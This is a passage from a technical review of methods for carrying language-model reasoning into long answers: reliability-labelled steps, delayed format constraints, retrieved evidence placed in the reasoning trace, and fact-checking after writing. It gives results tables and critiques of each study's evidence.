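The threshold depends on how bad a false claim is for the reader. Suppose that a true claim is worth u₁ and a false one costs u₂. Including a claim that is true with probability p has an expected value of p · u₁ − (1 − p) · u₂, so it is worth including if:

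p ≥ u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

The best overall scores came with a threshold τ between 0.4 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 suits a reader who considers a false claim two-thirds as harmful as a true claim is helpful. A doctor who considers a false claim nine times as harmful as a true one is helpful should use 0.9. At 0.4, a step can count as "reliable" even if three of its five claims have no support.

The approach, which the researchers call decoupling, separates reasoning from the answer less strictly than the book experiments do. The model writes the trace and the answer in one stream, and the unreliable steps stay in its context. A strict filter would delete those steps, and the answer would come from p(y | x, f(r)). Here the model has only learned to disregard them, so it could still use them.

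The model does respond to the labels, though. When the researchers randomly changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", its answers got longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. This shows that the labels affect how much the model writes, but not that it includes or drops the right claims.

### What the shorter answers cost

The table gives averages over five question sets, before and after this training. The overall score is VeriScore's F1@K, and recall counts supported claims only up to the target K.

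| Model | Overall score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 → 63.23 | 55.09 → 64.08 | 74.97 → 68.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 → 69.11 | 60.24 → 70.84 | 79.44 → 73.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 → 73.05 | 62.72 → 72.45 | 79.89 → 78.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 → 71.79 | 62.90 → 70.42 | 67.70 → 78.98 |

Precision rose by 7.5 to 10.6 points in these four models. The labels and rewritten answers compare well with an established alternative, since retraining Qwen3-14B with the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues brought its overall score to only 69.15.

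The Qwen3 models' answers also became 56 to 63 percent shorter, while their reasoning traces shrank by only 3 to 13 percent. *Only Say What You Know* describes the information loss as minimal, and Qwen3-14B's recall fell by only one point. But because recall has a ceiling, an answer can lose many supported claims without its recall falling. If K is 20, an answer that drops from 50 supported claims to 20 still has full recall.

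The study doesn't report how many supported claims the answers contained. If Qwen3-14B made as many claims per word as before, an answer 61 percent shorter would contain 39 percent as many claims. Because precision rose from 62.72 to 72.45, the number of supported claims would fall to roughly 45 percent of what it was (0.39 × 72.45 / 62.72). The true loss could be smaller if the model mostly cut filler. The shorter answers are better for readers who want something brief and accurate, but they may leave out much of what a reader would want from a detailed biography.

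The smaller models recovered some of their recall after a further stage of training, in which a larger trained model guided them token by token on their own outputs. Qwen3-4B's recall rose from 68.71 to 73.09 percent, and its precision from 64.08 to 64.99 percent.

### Whether the labels matter

Two ablations separate the labels from the rewritten answers. The scores below are averages of the published results on the five sets.

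| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Labelled traces, original answers | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| Unlabelled traces, rewritten answers | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| Labelled traces, rewritten answers | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Labels alone did little for Qwen3-14B, but adding them to the rewritten answers raised its score by 3.3 points and Llama's by 4.0. This is the best evidence among these methods that controlling what passes from the reasoning to a long answer can improve the answer. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to a model trained on the rewritten answers without any trace, because that model might have learned the same caution.

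VeriScore also supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so a model could score higher partly by avoiding true but obscure claims that a search fails to confirm.

Retrieved passages helped far more than the labels did. On biographies, this training raised Qwen3-14B's overall score from 43.47 to 54.70, while providing retrieved passages without the training raised it to 87.62. Using both raised it to 89.87.

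### Holding back the format

Programs that use a model's answer often need it in a fixed format, such as JSON, which puts information into named fields. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by blocking every token that would break it. If the blocking starts with the first token, the reasoning has to fit the format too.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, let the model reason in ordinary text and turn on the constraint only when it tries to end its output. With F for the format, the probability of an answer changes as follows:

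constraint from the start: p(y | x, F) = Σ p(r | x, F) · p(y | x, r, F)
constraint after the reasoning: p(y | x, F) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r, F)

They compared this with free text, with a constraint from the start, and with a larger second model that extracts the answer from the free text. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over nine versions of the prompt. In the shuffled-objects test, the model keeps track of people who swap things or dance partners. In the last-letters test, it joins the last letters of several words.

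| Model and test | Free text | Constraint from the start | Second model extracts | Constraint after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 66.2 | 48.9 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, shuffled objects | 1.0 | 15.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 91.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, last letters | 63.8 | 78.4 | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 89.9 | 85.7 | 92.1 | 93.4 |

Llama's rise from 1.0 to 39.2 percent comes from a change in how the answer is collected, not from better reasoning. The reasoning is identical in every column except "constraint from the start". In one example, the model correctly works out that Bob is dancing with Helga but doesn't give the letter of that option until the delayed constraint makes it do so. As in the experiments with split token budgets, part of the apparent loss came from a failure to collect the answer.

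*Thinking Before Constraining* also claims in its abstract that accuracy improves by up to 27 percent over free text. That figure matches the paper's largest gain over extraction by a second model, from 22.9 to 50.1 percent on a set of medical diagnoses.

Comparing a delayed format constraint with one applied from the start tests whether the format harms the reasoning itself. Delaying the constraint usually gave better results, but it gave worse results for Qwen3-8B on the last-letters task. The prompts also asked for a plain-text answer, so models that had to write JSON throughout were forced to go against their instructions.

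Switching too early can lower accuracy. When an opening brace could also trigger the switch, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 93.4 to 61.9 percent because the constraint interrupted the reasoning. With the correct trigger, the method adds only about 5 to 20 tokens.

Correctly formatted output can still contain a wrong answer. In one case, the model's reasoning ended with the answer 0, but the model then filled in 30. Delaying the format constraint could suit long documents with fixed sections, such as clinical notes, but Nguyen and colleagues tested only short answers.

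### Putting the evidence inside the trace

Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, moved retrieved passages from the prompt into the model's reasoning trace. They thought a model that corrects its own reasoning might also examine passages more critically if they were part of that reasoning. This brings the source and the reasoning closer together but, like the question-answer traces, it puts text from elsewhere into the model's trace.

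Moving the passages into the trace requires adding a few words there about how to use them, so Tang and colleagues also tested those words alone, leaving the passages in the prompt. The table gives average scores on four sets of factual questions, based on each answer's word overlap with the correct one.

| Model | Passages in prompt | Passages in prompt, instruction in trace | Passages and instruction in trace |
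|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

For the two smaller Qwen3 models, the instruction alone produced more than three-quarters of the gain. Moving the passages themselves had a clear effect only for Qwen3-32B. These results suggest that some of the benefit of a borrowed trace could come from the instructions around it, which the book experiments did not control for.

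The method also shortened Qwen3-32B's average output from 2,267 to 1,199 characters on one set of questions and from 1,760 to 787 on another.

Much of the benefit came from models resisting bad passages. In one example, a passage wrongly places Northern Ireland in the United States. The model repeated the mistake when the passage was in the prompt and corrected it when the passage was in the trace. When every passage contained the right answer, position made little difference, except for Qwen3-8B.

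Correcting a false passage makes an answer more accurate but less faithful to its source. Most people want that correction when they ask a factual question, but it would be a fault in a summary of a novel or a witness statement, where the model should report what the text contains. Tang and colleagues didn't test summaries, so their results don't show that evidence in the trace makes writing based on a document more faithful to it.

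### Checking a finished text

Reasoning can also come after the writing. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* compared five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using Wikipedia passages and factual answers in which language models had planted errors. Thinking helped the Qwen3 models find and correct the false statements.

The reasoning traces show how thinking can help a model check facts. One text wrongly stated that Samsung televisions run webOS. With thinking on, a model correctly identified webOS as LG's system and Tizen as Samsung's. Thinking also kept models from flagging true statements as errors. In one case, a model confirmed a correct statement about who directed a film.

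A search tool generally helped more than thinking, especially for weaker models. Fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs of true and altered texts helped models with the same kind of errors but made them worse on other researchers' tests of English text and of agents.

How well a check works depends heavily on the model. In the main test on English passages, Qwen3-8B scored 53.8 percent at telling true texts from altered ones, compared with 50 percent for always answering "uncertain". It corrected only 15 percent of the errors it located. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9 percent and corrected 86 percent of those it located. Models that invented less when writing also tended to locate errors more precisely, so a model that writes unreliable answers is probably also poor at checking them.

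The test used planted errors and ended once the corrections were made. It didn't compare complete texts before and after checking, so it doesn't yet show how much the better detection would improve the accuracy of a long answer. A checker could also change a true statement into a false one.

### How the methods compare

None of these studies tested its method against the others on the same task, so the table compares their designs and evidence, not their scores.

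| Method | What passes to the answer | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer traces | All the items, along with the source text | A further reading of the source for each description | Tested on long descriptions from two collections; clear gains with 128,000 tokens of text, mixed or negative results elsewhere, no human ratings |
| Marked steps | The whole trace, with labels | Fact-checking and training beforehand; each answer then takes 21 to 37 percent less time | Tested on long answers in five models, with useful ablations; loss of detail not measured directly |
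| Delayed format | All the reasoning, in ordinary text | About 5 to 20 tokens | Good evidence that it makes short answers easier to collect; mixed evidence on the reasoning itself |
| Evidence in the trace | The passages and the model's reasoning about them | None after retrieval; outputs are about half as long | Gains in four models on short questions, much of them from the added instruction |
| Check after writing | Corrections | A further pass, and ideally a search | Better detection of planted errors; effect on finished texts untested |

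Question-answer traces and marked steps have the most direct evidence on long answers, but they address different problems. The traces help when the writing model has too much text to search, while the step labels help when it can't distinguish reliable from unreliable recalled information. Separate weights could still protect the trace from training pressure on the answer, but the gains with Lead-128k didn't depend on them.
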